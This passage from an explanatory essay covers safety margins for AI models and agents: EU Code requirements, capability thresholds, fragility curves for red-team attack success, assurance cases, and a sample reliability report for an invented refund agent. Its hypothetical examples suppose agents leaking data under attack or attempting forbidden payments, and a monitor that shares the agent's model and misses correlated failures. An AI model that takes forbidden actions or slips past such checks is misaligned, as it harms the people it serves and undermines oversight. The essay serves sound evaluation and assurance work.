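The Code does not set a number, a unit or a level of confidence for the margin. Developers may express the risk itself in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", so a written judgement that the margin is wide enough could satisfy the requirement. They must give the EU's AI Office the details of the margin and the foreseeable conditions that would undermine their reasoning. The public gets a summary at most, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Two developers could therefore use very different margins without outsiders being able to compare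 them.

Regulators have good reason not to prescribe a single margin, because they know much less about how AI models vary than about how aircraft wings do. But a developer can calculate a margin for its own test. Suppose a model enters a dangerous tier if it completes 50% of a set of 200 hacking tasks, and it currently completes 28%. The developer might add 9 points for abilities that its tests failed to bring out and 8 points for improvements before the next assessment. The total is 45%, which is 5 points below the threshold. But with only 200 tasks, the 28% is uncertain by about 6 points in either direction, so the model has no clear margin.

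The allowance for later improvements could be large. Under the Code, developers should update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimated, they will grow by a factor of 3.2 in six months. That trend is based on comparing new models with earlier ones. A model already on sale would probably improve more slowly, through better tools and instructions. A developer planning its next model would need the larger allowance.

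Safeguards need a margin in a different unit, such as the number of attempts or hours an attacker needs to get past a filter. The share of hacking tasks that a model can complete does not measure how hard that is.

### What developers report

Developers mostly express danger as a capability threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that companies apply these thresholds differently. Under Meta's 2025 framework, crossing a threshold can stop development or release, while under Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks from the same year, it triggers stronger safety and security measures. The paper also found that developers often leave out the safety margin that regulatory documents such as the Code ask for. It contrasts this with aviation, where the regulator, rather than each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

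Reporting that a model is below a threshold, without giving the margin, doesn't distinguish a model that barely passed from one far below the threshold. Publishing the score would help, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that a number can give a false sense of precision if it hides the uncertainty.

For safeguards, developers can report how often attacks succeed after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. This is a fragility curve with the number of attempts as the load, and it can reveal differences that a single rate would hide. Suppose testers try to make two invented agents leak data in many different scenarios. Each attempt against agent C has a 2% chance of success in every scenario. Attempts against agent D succeed half the time in 4% of scenarios and never in the others:

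| Attempts per scenario | Attack success, agent C | Attack success, agent D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% |
| 100 | 87% | 4% |

The agents look equally safe after one attempt, but a persistent attacker would nearly always succeed against agent C. Agent D's developer could remove the whole problem by fixing a few scenarios.

To turn this curve into a margin, testers must also choose how many attempts to expect and what probability of failure to accept. Suppose attackers usually give up after five attempts. Agent C reaches a 50% chance of failure after 35 attempts, which gives a margin of 7. But it passes 5%, the level used in the nuclear calculation, after three attempts. By that standard its margin is 0.6 and it is too weak for the attackers it is likely to meet, which a reader could not tell from a reported margin of 7 alone.

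A developer that reports total expert hours should also publish the number of teams and the hours each one spent. If ten teams spend 40 hours each on an agent and none breaks it, the developer can report 400 hours without a successful attack. Those hours make up only ten campaigns, however, and a success rate of up to 26% per campaign would still be plausible. The result also provides no direct evidence about one team that works for 400 hours and builds on what it learns. If the chance of success per hour stayed constant at the highest plausible level, that team would succeed 95% of the time.

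### A margin as part of a larger argument

Even a well-measured margin describes only the agent under test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings. They point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own.

Aircraft accidents support their view. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, modern aircraft accidents involving software have come from faults in the requirements, never from a failure to check that the software met them. In the Boeing 737 crashes linked to the MCAS flight-control software, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. More tests against the same requirements would probably not have prevented those crashes.

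Engineers can usually explain why conventional software works, but nobody understands a learned model in that kind of detail. Testers therefore have to treat the model as a black box, and Bloomfield and Rushby think that red-teaming and random tests of a black box give "very low confidence".

Some researchers want an assurance case instead of a score. An assurance case is a structured argument that links the evidence to a claim about safety. In it, the assessors should state how safe the system is and how confident they are. For instance, they might be 95% confident that it will have less than one critical failure in a billion hours. They must also answer every recorded doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

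This is a strong objection to releasing an agent on the basis of a good test score, but a weaker one to measuring margins, because a margin can be part of the evidence an assurance case needs. Nuclear engineers already work this way when they put a tank's fragility curve into a model of the whole plant.

Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden payment in one task in 1,000 under the worst expected conditions, and a separate program blocks 99% of forbidden payments. If the two fail independently, one task in 100,000 ends in a forbidden payment. But if the blocker is a copy of the agent's model and misses half of the agent's mistakes, the rate is one in 2,000. Testing the agent can measure how often it attempts forbidden payments, but only an analysis of the whole system can show how often they go through. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume that failures are independent,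 even when they build the two parts separately.

The argument also has to justify using a measurement, such as the agent tolerating 12% tool errors in a sandbox, to draw useful conclusions about the errors it will encounter in deployment.

### A sample report

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs three things: a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the claim holds, and evidence, which expires when the system changes. A report on an invented agent that handles refunds for an online shop could put this into practice as follows:

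| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Load and unit | Percentage of tool calls that return a temporary error |
| Failure criterion | The agent pays a wrong refund, misses one that is due or exceeds its permissions. Passing the task to a person is not a failure |
| Test | 400 randomly chosen past requests, run once at each of six error rates |
| Failure rate at each load | 1% of tasks with no errors, 2% at 5% errors, 4% at 10%, 7% at 15%, 11.5% at 20%, 27.5% at 30% |
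| Failure threshold | 12% errors, the load at which 5% of tasks fail (95% confidence interval 9% to 15%) |
| Expected load in use | 0.5% errors on average, 3% in the worst hour of the past 90 days |
| Margin | 3, from the lower end of the interval divided by the worst hour (best estimate 4) |
| Failure rate in use | About 1.1% of tasks (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4% to 2.5%) |
| Not tested | Lasting tool failures, plausible wrong values, deliberate attacks |
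| Version | Model of 3 November 2026, system prompt 14, tool release 8.2 |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the company changes the model, prompt, tools or permissions, or if errors exceed 3% in any hour |

A company should read the margin together with the failure rate in use. The agent has a margin of 3, but it still fails in 1% of tasks when every tool works, and these ordinary mistakes account for about nine tenths of its failures. The company would prevent more wrong refunds by correcting these mistakes than by making the agent tolerate more tool errors.

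A fuller report would also give the error rate at which the agent starts passing most tasks to a person. This rate is the equivalent of the operating limit in HALT.

The confidence interval accounts for the limited number of tasks, but not for differences between injected errors and real ones. Nuclear engineers would include that kind of uncertainty too. If the tester thought a real error might do 1.5 times as much harm as an injected one, the lower end of the interval would fall from 9% to 6%, and the margin from 3 to 2.
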